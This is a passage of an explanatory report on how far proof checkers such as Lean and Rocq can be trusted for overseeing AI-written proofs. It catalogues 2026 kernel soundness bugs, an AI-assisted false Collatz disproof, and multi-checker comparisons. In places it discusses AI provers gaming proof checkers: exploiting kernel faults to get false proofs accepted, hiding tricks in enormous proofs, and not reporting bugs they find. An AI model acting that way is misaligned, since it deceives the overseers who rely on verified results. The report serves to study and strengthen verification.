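The report can also show that the trusted base has grown. Lean can speed up a long calculation by running it as compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation. A proof that uses one of these axioms depends on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and outside checkers cannot confirm it because they do not have that compiler.

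Anyone who relies on the report must also trust the code that prints it. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) noted that this code is part of the user interface and may have bugs, and he recommended that an independent checking tool trace the axioms itself.

### Why the proof's author drops out

A sound kernel accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the axioms. This holds whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so an overseer does not need to know whether the author was competent, honest or human. Repeated attempts also add no risk, since a sound kernel never accepts an invalid proof.

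The author of a proof is irrelevant only to whether the proof is valid. Pollack treats which theorem it proves as a separate question, and a person still has to answer that by reading the formal statement, the definitions it depends on and any assumptions. The reader can skip the lemmas and definitions that appear only in the proof, which may make up almost all of an AI system's output.

Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It also warns that tactics can perform any action on the computer that runs them, and that a file can change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. A hostile author could therefore interfere with the check before the kernel receives anything. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends writing the statement separately and using Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and checks the exported result against that statement.

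## Soundness bugs found in proof assistants

An overseer can ignore who wrote a proof only if the kernel that checks it is sound, and real kernels contain bugs. In 2026, people found bugs that let the official kernels of both Rocq and Lean accept proofs of False.

### Why one proof of False voids every guarantee

In Lean, a proof of "False implies P" is a function that turns any proof of False into a proof of P. False has no proofs, so the function has no cases to cover, and the kernel correctly accepts it for every statement P. If someone gets the kernel to accept a proof of False, they can apply this function to it to get a proof of any statement.

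A false equation has the same effect in ordinary arithmetic. If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by 5 gives 0 = 5, so we could prove that a program that makes five errors makes none.

Proofs that do not use a soundness bug remain valid, but the faulty kernel also accepts proofs that exploit it. Anyone who relies on a theorem therefore needs to check its proof again with a repaired kernel.

### Where the faults are

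The developers of Rocq, whose name was Coq until 2025, keep a public list of critical bugs in its stable releases since version 8.0. The copy for version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed faults and six unfixed ones. It includes examples from four different places:

| Place | What goes wrong | Example from Coq |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | The rules or axioms contradict each other, even if the code follows them exactly | An axiom about sets contradicted the rule for recursive definitions |
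| The kernel's implementation | The rules are consistent, but the code skips or misapplies one | The kernel treated "two levels up" in the hierarchy of types as "one level up" |
| Compiled code | A fast version of a calculation gives a different result from its logical definition | An evaluator mixed up values in data types with more than 256 basic forms |
| The surrounding program | Another part of the system misreports what the kernel accepted | The report on a proof's assumptions leaves out an unsafe setting |

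A fault in the logic is especially troublesome for oversight, because people who write a new kernel from the same rules will reproduce it. Coq's library of sets assumed that two statements are equal if they imply each other. This axiom conflicted with Coq's rule for deciding which recursive definitions to accept, though Lean has the same axiom, `propext`, without any known contradiction. The Coq library was inconsistent from version 6.1 until October 2014, when developers tightened the rule.

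Errors in the code that checks recursion can also make a proof assistant unsound, even when its logic is sound. A recursive function calls itself, and the kernel has to make sure that the calls eventually stop. If it accepted a function that never stops, someone could define a number n equal to n + 1, and subtracting n from both sides would give 0 = 1. Red Hat (2026) recorded a fault of this kind in Rocq on 24 August. Part of the kernel's check ignored calls between functions that call each other, so the kernel accepted some definitions that never stop. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703*, this fault entered the kernel in version 8.20, and developers fixed it in 9.2.0. The bug list for 8.20 does not mention it, so such lists give only a minimum count.

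Kernels also have to evaluate expressions, which is slow when done step by step from the logical definitions. Rocq therefore has two faster evaluators, one that translates expressions into code for a virtual machine and one that translates them into code for the computer's own processor. Sixteen of the 49 fixed faults affected only these evaluators. One of the 16 was a translation error that gave two different names the same form, which made it possible to treat True and False as the same. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, uses neither evaluator, so none of the 16 affected it.

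Faults outside the kernel mislead people about what the kernel has accepted. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command serves the same purpose as Lean's `#print axioms`. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* explains that the command's report can fail to mention that an author switched off a safety check in part of a proof, so it shows no problem with a theorem that depends on a contradiction. This fault affects every version since 8.6 and is still listed as unfixed, although coqchk rejects the resulting file. In a discussion among Isabelle users, Schmalz gave the simpler example that nothing prevents someone from configuring the program to read "False" as "True". kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a memory overflow from April 2026 in Lean's runtime, which is also outside the kernel.

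### Rocq's record

The usual estimate for Rocq is about one critical bug a year, but the dates on the list suggest that this fits its early history better than its recent history. Developers fixed six of the 49 faults between 2004 and 2013 and the other 43 between 2014 and 2024, or about four a year in the later period. Part of the increase may come from people searching harder. But Rocq also gained features in this period, such as built-in floating-point numbers and arrays, and many of the later faults are in the code for those features.

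Template polymorphism alone left the kernel with at least one soundness bug for more than 13 years. Developers added this feature, which lets people reuse a data type at different levels of the hierarchy of types, on 23 May 2006. The list includes four faults from it, which developers fixed in 2011, 2014, August 2019 and November 2019. The August repair had not removed the last one.

The list also estimates how likely people are to run into each fault, with comments such as "unlikely to be activated by chance". These estimates are useful to mathematicians who want their proofs to be correct, but they do not cover an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted, because such a system has a reason to look for the unlikely cases.

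### Two faults in Lean's kernel in July 2026

Two soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel became public in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. A proof under construction can contain free variables, which stand for things the proof has assumed, but none should remain once it is finished. The kernel enforced this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents later proofs cannot use.

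A malicious program could exploit the gap only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The gap did not affect people who checked proofs with Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

The other fault, issue 14576, was more serious because it could get past Comparator. It came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

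On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the kernel accepted it, and the axiom report showed no axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the fault. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says that the developers had a fix an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before they merged it.

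The fault was in how the kernel handled nested data types. A tree, for example, can be defined as a value and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. In some definitions, the translation dropped a part that nothing else used, so the kernel never checked it. An author could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove False.

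Lean's ordinary front end did check that part and would have caught the error, so only a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the fault. Usually the kernel catches mistakes made by the larger programs around it, not the reverse. De Moura classes the fault as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated fault let the invalid expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that strong models had become able to find the Lean fault. In either case, an author who aims at two checkers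 can defeat both, even when their faults are unrelated. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these data types is a port of the official code.

According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026), the repaired version came out on 28 July, the day of the report. Brossard (2026) was therefore mistaken in stating, in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* of 2 August, that no stable release contained the fix. Brossard's more useful point concerns certification under Common Criteria, an international standard for security products. Its highest level requires a mathematical proof that a product's implementation matches its specification. If a company had used Lean for such a proof, the certificate would rest on an unsafe assumption until someone checked the proof again with a repaired kernel. Brossard also noted that the Lean project had not enabled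 private vulnerability reporting on GitHub. Without a private channel, the details of a fault are likely to become public before the repair does.

### More faults in August and September

Brossard quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting soundness bugs. The next releases bore him out. Lean's release notes for 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list 12 changes to make the kernel safer:

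| Kind of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Fix for a soundness bug, including the two from July | 5 |
| Fix for a possible soundness bug | 1 |
| Fix for something not known to affect soundness | 2 |
| Extra checks as a precaution | 4 |

Two of the five soundness bugs could get past Comparator unless people also used an external checker such as nanoda. One was issue 14576, and the other was in how the kernel compared levels in the type hierarchy.

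Lean 4.33.0 still contained at least one more bug. To save time, the kernel stores which expressions it has already found to be equal, but whether it used a stored result could depend on hashes, short numbers computed from the expressions. The same comparison could therefore succeed at one stage and fail at another, and someone used this to prove False with a specially designed data type. Developers have since replaced the faulty method. The false proof is now a public test for checkers (Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*), and the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean all reject it.

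The developers also began to forbid whole classes of suspicious input. In Lean's release candidate of 21 August 2026, the kernel was changed to reject any data type that refers to itself in an irregular form, because such references could occur in places that the other checks did not reach. This may exclude a few harmless definitions, but that is a minor drawback compared with the gain in soundness.

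Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September 2026, report fixes for three more soundness bugs, all found through adversarial testing in which AI models try to break the kernel. In total, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in under eight weeks.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an example of a fault outside the kernel. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof takes 13 million lines of Lean. The article shows a supposed proof that fits in a screenshot, with the blue ticks that normally mark a completed proof.

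The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string. For an extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the entire original. Lean could prove one result from the definition and the other by running the compiled code, which together implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

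About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the part of the bug that made the compiled code read memory unsafely. The developers merged it about three hours after the report. Removing the remaining mismatch between the code and the definition took five days.

Trail of Bits emphasises that this was not a kernel bug. The proof used the compiled result as an extra axiom, and `#print axioms` listed it. The proof would have failed Koomullil's rule of accepting only Lean's three standard axioms. Treating compiled results as axioms is safer than adding fast evaluators to the kernel, as Rocq does, because a reader can see when a proof depends on compiled code.

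However, the axiom report does not protect people who run verified programs. If someone proved a program correct using only the logical definition of the text function, the report would show no problem, but the compiled program could still behave differently from the one in the proof.

### Whether faulty kernels can end the regress

On one reading of this record, a kernel is ordinary software that a capable AI system can break, so it needs oversight like everything else. The title of the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* states this sceptical view. The Collatz case is the best evidence for it, because Lean's manual recommended Comparator for checking possibly dishonest proofs, and someone who followed that advice on 25 July could have accepted a false proof.

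AI models now do much of the searching for faults in proof assistants, so a sceptic can object that oversight still depends on trusting AI. This is true when a model reports finding no fault, because the report is evidence that the kernel is sound only if people can trust that the model searched properly and is not withholding a fault. When a model does find a fault, it can produce a proof of False, and anyone can run the kernel to see whether it accepts that proof, without having to trust the model.

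The bugs can also be read as evidence that a kernel can be a good stopping point. Each fault had a cause that people could find in the code. Repairing it once protected every later proof, and anyone who had kept older proofs could recheck them using only computing time. A bad disposition trained into an AI assistant can't be fixed this way, because nobody can point to the faulty line and correct it. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the weakness of proof assistants was "obvious and well-known" but was still excited about generated code with proofs, if people use it sensibly.

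The fast repairs make this reading look stronger than it is. The hour is counted from the report, but an overseer is exposed from the day the fault enters the kernel. Repairs also take time to reach users. Red Hat received a report of another Rocq fault in its Fedora operating system on 24 August. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that the company closed the case, with repaired packages, on 6 October.

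The recorded bugs are also the ones that somebody noticed and chose to report. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention because a real one would be major news. A false proof that an AI-written program meets its specification would look like many valid ones, and an AI system trying to get it accepted would have no reason to report the bug.

The second reading is still more convincing when people can undo a decision. If a theorem turns out to depend on a soundness bug, they can withdraw it and everything built on it. Checking again is much less useful after an irreversible step, such as releasing a dangerous system. One kernel's acceptance of a proof is not enough to justify such a step if the proof's author could have searched for faults in the kernel. Relying on a single kernel would be easier to justify if its developers stopped adding features and determined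 searches found fewer and fewer faults. Eight weeks of repairs to Lean is too short a period to show whether that is happening.

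## How a proof checker is itself checked

People can check a proof checker by proving that it is sound, which needs another checker to check that proof, or by building several checkers and comparing their results. A soundness proof covers every input but rests on assumptions. Comparison needs fewer assumptions, but it reveals a fault only if at least one checker lacks it.

### Milawa's levels

Milawa, which Jared Davis presented in 2009, is the self-verifying prover with 11 levels of checkers. Before Milawa starts using Level 2, Level 1 must accept a proof of this theorem:

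*For every x, if Level 2 accepts x as a proof of a statement, then that statement has a Level 1 proof.*

For example, Level 2 might turn "A or B" into "B or A" in one step, while Level 1 needs several primitive steps. The theorem guarantees that those steps always exist, so Level 2 can skip them. If a Level 2 rule could prove something that Level 1 could not, the theorem would be false, and a sound Level 1 would reject any supposed proof of it.

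This theorem and those for the higher levels do not establish that a statement with a Level 1 proof is true. If Level 1 were unsound, the levels above it would give no protection. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Davis closed this gap by using another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa accepts only true statements. Their proof takes account of the machine code that runs Milawa. People who accept this result have to trust HOL4 instead of Milawa's code.

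### The cost of Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, explains why the trust had to move to another system. Take a theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Let Con(T) be the statement that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so Con(T) is a statement of arithmetic that T can express. Gödel's theorem says:

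If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Suppose a checker accepts every valid proof in T. If T could prove that this checker never accepts a proof of False, then T could also prove Con(T), the statement that T contains no proof of False. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the checker sound, and such a proof needs at least one assumption that T lacks. An inconsistent T could prove its checker sound, because it proves everything, so a theory's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence anyway. Milawa's levels avoid the problem because their theorems establish only that each level proves nothing that Level 1 could not.

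For Lean, the extra assumption concerns very large infinite sets. Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with n inaccessible cardinals added for each whole number n. An inaccessible cardinal is a size of infinite set so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) goes further and shows that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can.

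*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes Lean's logic as just slightly stronger than the set theory that mathematicians commonly treat as their official foundation. The extra strength, which corresponds to assuming that certain inaccessible cardinals exist, adds little risk for most purposes. Set theorists have worked with such cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, and a false theorem is much more likely to come from a mistake in a kernel's code.

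### Candle

Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. (Kumar is also the person who published the false Collatz disproof.) Its soundness proof, which they wrote in HOL4, connects four layers:

| Layer | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Logic | The rules lead only to statements that are true in a model built from sets |
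| Kernel | Its functions create theorems only by those rules |
| Surrounding program | Users' code cannot create a theorem in any other way |
| Machine code | It behaves as the source program does |

Together, these results mean that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. A missing check like the one behind Lean's July fault would have made the proof fail at the kernel layer, because a function without the check could create theorems that the rules forbid.

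HOL4 uses essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so Gödel's limit applies here too. The argument for the logic layer assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove on its own. Candle also had an easier starting point than Lean, since HOL Light's kernel is less than a tenth the size of Lean's.

### Lean4Lean

Lean's official kernel has no comparable proof. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is the longest-running attempt at one. Because the checker is written in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove theorems about it. Carneiro's paper and the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), describe this state of progress:

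| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Working checker for Lean 4 | Complete, and 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel |
| Formal definition of Lean's core rules | Complete |
| Theorems about those rules | Some proved, others only stated |
| Proof that the checker's code follows the rules | Done for representative functions |
| Rules for what new data types may add | Not settled |
| Machine-checked proof that Lean's logic is sound | Not done |

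The rules are unsettled for data types, the part of Lean that most needs them. The July fault was in the code for nested data types, which Lean 4 added and Carneiro's older consistency proof does not cover directly. The paper calls the treatment of data types a "known gap". It also presents Lean's history as a warning, because nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history, and the faults came in when developers extended the kernel for speed. Work on the unfinished proof has already exposed a soundness bug, which developers then fixed.

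### con-leche and con-ron

Two newer checkers are con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. ENTER.CO's article on the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, reports that con-leche and nanoda both come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This is doubtful for nanoda, since a version from July 2026 accepted the false Collatz disproof. The claim is more plausible for con-leche, but the article does not give the logic of the proof or its assumptions, and it makes no claim about con-ron.

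Gödel's theorem limits what can be guaranteed about con-leche. If the checker accepts every proof that is valid in Lean's logic, then Lean, if consistent, cannot prove that the checker never accepts a proof of False. The guarantee must then rest on an extra assumption or cover something weaker, such as that con-leche follows Lean's typing rules. Con-leche might instead handle only part of Lean. This need not exclude much, because any single proof uses only finitely many levels of Lean's hierarchy of types, and a checker could limit the number of levels. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to read con-leche's theorem to see what it establishes. Extending the guarantee from con-leche's Lean code to con-ron's Rust code would need a further proof.

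The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for Lean checkers, includes a valid 669-megabyte test called con-leche. The official kernel and the checker also named con-leche both accept it. If the file contains a proof that the con-leche checker is sound, that checker's acceptance is weak evidence, because an unsound checker might accept a false proof of its own soundness. Acceptance by separately written checkers is stronger evidence.

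### Compilers and processors

A proof that a checker's source code is sound still requires trust in the compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also adds this behaviour to every new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete the change from the compiler's source code, and people who read that code will find nothing wrong, even though each new copy of the compiler still passes on the hidden behaviour. A similar attack on a proof checker could make it accept one particular false proof.

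David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to test for this attack. You compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If compilation is deterministic and neither original compiler is corrupted, the final program will match the suspect compiler's executable byte for byte. If only one of the original compilers carries a hidden change, the two programs will differ.

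Candle's developers produced its machine code by running CakeML, a verified compiler, inside HOL4's logic. No ordinary compiler could therefore alter Candle, though one still compiled HOL4 itself.

*Keel* (2026) describes a checker with a proof that covers its C code. The checker has to run in the Linux kernel, which cannot accommodate the supporting software that compiled Lean code needs, so the developers modelled part of the C language in Lean and wrote the checker in that part. They proved that it accepts a certificate only if a simpler checker written in Lean would accept it. The C version may reject a valid certificate when it runs out of memory or time, so it is sound but incomplete. Its memory and time are limited because a small malicious certificate could otherwise trigger a calculation large enough to stall the whole system. Users still have to trust the C compiler.

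People who rely on a proof checker also have to trust the processor it runs on. A proof about machine code uses a mathematical model of the chip, and a real chip can differ from that model. Intel's early Pentium processors, for example, gave wrong answers to some divisions because a table in the hardware had missing entries. Running the check again on another maker's processor guards against this kind of design fault and random memory errors.

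### Whether verifiers need verifiers without end

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI control, has argued that every verifier needs another verifier, which leads to an infinite regress. The 2026 preprint on the unverifiability of AGI alignment similarly concludes that a finite tower of verifiers always has an uncertified top. Both claims are correct if "certified" means formally proved. For example, Candle's soundness proof depends on HOL4, and a proof that HOL4 is sound would depend on some other system.

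This does not mean that oversight can never end. Like judging Ashby's thermostat, verifying a kernel is work that people do only once for each version. An extra level of verification also makes an accidental error less likely to go undetected. A fault in Candle's kernel could remain undetected only if HOL4 accepted an invalid step in the soundness proof exactly where the fault breaks the argument, or if the theorem or its assumptions were wrong in a way that hid the fault.

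Yampolskiy's objection is stronger when one AI system writes both a checker and its soundness proof. If the AI knew of a bug in HOL4, it could plant a fault in the checker and use the bug to hide it. The remedy is to check the soundness proof with other proof checkers that the AI had no reason to expect, which adds the other method, comparison between checkers.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Carneiro lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as the ways to prevent mistakes in a proof assistant. He considers testing the weakest against soundness bugs, because these bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. A shared test suite is more useful than one developer's tests, because a case that one developer overlooked may already have caused a bug in another developer's system.

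In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) opened a discussion of a test suite for proof checkers on 19 January. Just over an hour later, a user pointed out that the checker nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. In late November 2026, with a round still in progress, the Arena had 36 entries. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases that do not count towards the score. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it does not support, and crashes and timeouts also count as declined.

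| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel (C++) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean (Rust) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda (Rust) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-leche (Lean) | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron (Rust) | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 min |
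| Lean4Lean (Lean) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel (Vow) | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | Not completed |

The times show that a second checker can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about a minute of computing time. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs and nine accept between one and six. A perfect score means that a checker has none of the faults the suite covers. Because the tests are public, developers can fix their programs until they pass, so the score is weaker evidence about undiscovered faults.

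These 36 entries are also not all independent programs, since several are versions of one another in different languages. A third entry, con-agua, is written in assembly language and has the same counts as con-leche and con-ron, which suggests that the three share a design. If they do, their agreement is evidence against compiler faults but not against a mistake in the design. The page *Checker "kiota"* states that kiota is written from scratch and is "Not a nanoda fork".

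Even programs with different names make the same mistakes. Six of the nine faulty entries, from four apparently separate families, accept the same invalid proof. Consider one entry from each family, with 2, 2, 3 and 4 wrong acceptances. If each program's errors were spread at random over the 97 tests, the chance of all four failing the same test would be about 1 in 19,000. Picking the four after seeing the results exaggerates the coincidence, but some tests are clearly harder than others for all the programs. An AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, one of the four. Its description, on the page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, is "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", which its two wrong acceptances disprove.

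### How much a second checker adds

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the case for cross-checking by saying that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The benefit depends heavily on how unlikely that is. Suppose that two checkers each miss 1 false proof in 1,000. If p is this rate and s is the share of each checker's misses that the other also makes for a common reason, the chance that both miss a false proof is approximately:

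P(both miss) ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

| Shared misses | Chance that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One tenth | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If two checkers share only a tenth of their misses, the pair misses 100 times as many errors as it would if the checkers were independent. Adding a third checker that shares the same tenth would hardly help, because all three would still miss the same 1 in 10,000 errors.

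In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor, and ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and in the worst cases eight did. This was far more than independent failures would produce, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult. A second program can still be useful, but multiplying the programs' failure rates is not justified without evidence that the failures are independent.

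Both calculations also assume that false proofs arrive at random. If a prover made 10,000 random attempts against checkers with a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one false proof accepted. If the checkers' errors were fully independent, the same chance would require a million attempts, which may not be difficult for a machine. A capable prover can instead read the checkers' source code and look for a false proof that all of them accept. Adding different checkers makes such a proof rarer and harder to find, but only a soundness proof can show that none exists.

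### A bet on expert review

If a false proof did get past the checkers, people might still notice it. In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether they would, with the winner's chosen charity receiving the money. One is a formal-methods researcher who also works in cybersecurity, and the other reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

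- It claims a significant result and passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- At least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers that it is flawed.

The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a formal statement that subtly fails to express the claimed result.

The researcher argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to reward models in training for accepted Lean proofs, and that training by reward regularly produces models that cheat. As models improve, their cheating should become harder for people to spot. The researcher's experience in security also suggests that attackers find routes nobody had considered, including physical effects in computer memory.

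The reviewer agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that AI systems will exploit them, but expects the Lean community to catch the exploits quickly. A trick that gets a false proof past the kernel tends to fail when people examine it another way. For example, writing the faulty data type from the false Collatz disproof back out as ordinary source code produces an error. An attacker also needs distinctive tools to interfere with Lean, and people can search for them. And a proof that exploits the kernel has to pass through an exported file that contains only data, so experts can inspect it without running the attacker's code.

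The reviewer's case is convincing for a short proof but weaker for a very large one, as the reviewer partly concedes, because a language model could hide a small trick in 100 million lines of code. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis already has about 17 million lines, which two people could not read in 48 hours. They would have to rely on automated searches, which work best for tricks somebody has thought to look for. The reviewer also admits giving little attention to misleading formal statements. If one of those decided the bet, the researcher would win even though every checker had worked correctly.

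## Bugs in SMT solvers, program verifiers and static analysers

Proving software correct in a proof assistant has traditionally taken a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who has worked on both verification and testing, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 for every line of code. AI models are reducing this work, but many people who check software use more automatic tools.

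A program verifier, such as Dafny, turns a program and its specification into questions for an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A static analyser examines a program without running it and approximates everything the program could do. These tools have no aims and are meant to give the same answer each time they are given the same question. But people have found far more wrong answers from them than from proof kernels.

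### From a function to a solver's question

This Dafny function calculates what is left in an account after a withdrawal:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (rest: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
  ensures 0 <= rest <= balance
{
  rest := balance - amount;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which anyone who calls the function must guarantee. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the function must then deliver. To verify the function, Dafny asks the solver to look for a counterexample, meaning values that meet the precondition, follow the code and break the postcondition:

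1. 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance
2. rest = balance − amount
3. It is not the case that 0 ≤ rest ≤ balance

If the conditions are satisfiable, the solver has found a way for the function to fail. If they are unsatisfiable, no such failure exists and Dafny reports success. Here they are unsatisfiable, because subtracting an amount between 0 and the balance leaves a remainder between 0 and the balance. If the programmer had forgotten to rule out negative amounts, the solver could have returned a balance of 10, an amount of −5 and a remainder of 15.

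Verifying a loop takes more help from the programmer. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that goes through a list and keeps track of an upper bound. The programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element so far. The verifier then sends the solver three queries, which check whether the invariant holds at the start, whether each pass through the loop preserves it, and whether it implies the postcondition at the end. A simplified version of the second query is 27 lines long, but the original is about 6,000 lines because the verifier adds axioms about lists and other standard data.

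These axioms have to be right too. *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (Reger, Suda and Voronkov, 2017) describes a mistake in Vampire, an automatic theorem prover that also adds its own axioms. One axiom lacked a "not" and so implied that the absolute value of 1 is −1. Vampire could therefore derive a contradiction from its axioms alone. The developers took some time to notice because few problems used that axiom. They later added a check that every proof uses something from the input.

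A verified program can still be wrong if there is a fault at any of these stages:

| Stage | What must be right |
|---|---|
| Specification | The conditions express what people want |
| Translation into Boogie, an intermediate language | The translated program means the same as the original |
| Generation of questions | The questions cover every way to break the specification |
| Background axioms | They are true of the data they describe |
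| SMT solver | It answers "unsatisfiable" only if there is no solution |
| Compiler and processor | The running program does what the source code says |

Donaldson considers faults in the compiler particularly insidious, because neither code review nor verification examines the code it produces.

### Why the solver has no small core

A Lean tactic has to produce a proof term for the kernel to check, but an SMT solver in ordinary use returns only its answer. The solver can support "satisfiable" with values that meet the conditions, but no such values exist for "unsatisfiable", the answer that means a program has passed verification. Unless the solver also produces a proof, the verifier's result depends on the whole solver being correct.

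Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the two solvers that verifiers use most. Z3 is about 100 times as large as Lean's kernel. The solvers are this large because people use them for many different tasks, each with its own kinds of data and its own shortcuts. Sundance, which Shah and colleagues wrote only for program verification, has 13,612 lines, nearly three times as many as Lean's kernel. It solved 90.2% of a test set of verification questions within a minute, compared with 95.3% for cvc5, so a much smaller solver is practical for this job.

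### Fuzzing and differential testing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. This reveals crashes at once, but wrong answers are harder to spot because the tester doesn't know the right answer to a generated formula. Differential testing addresses this by giving the same formula to two solvers. If one answers "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", one of them is wrong. The tester can then put the values from the solver that answered "satisfiable" into the formula. If they make it true, the other solver is wrong.

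Researchers who test solvers call both a wrong "satisfiable" and a wrong "unsatisfiable" a soundness bug. Only a wrong "unsatisfiable" makes a verifier accept a faulty program, whereas a wrong "satisfiable" makes it reject a correct one. Counts of soundness bugs in solvers therefore include some that would not make a verifier accept a faulty program.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) tested SMT solvers with a fuzzer of only 212 lines of code, described in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*. It takes an existing formula and replaces an operator with another that accepts the same types of data, such as "equals" with "greater than". In one year, they reported 1,092 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The solvers' developers confirmed 819, including 184 soundness bugs, 157 of them in Z3. By comparison, people had reported fewer than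 150 soundness bugs in Z3 between April 2015 and October 2019.

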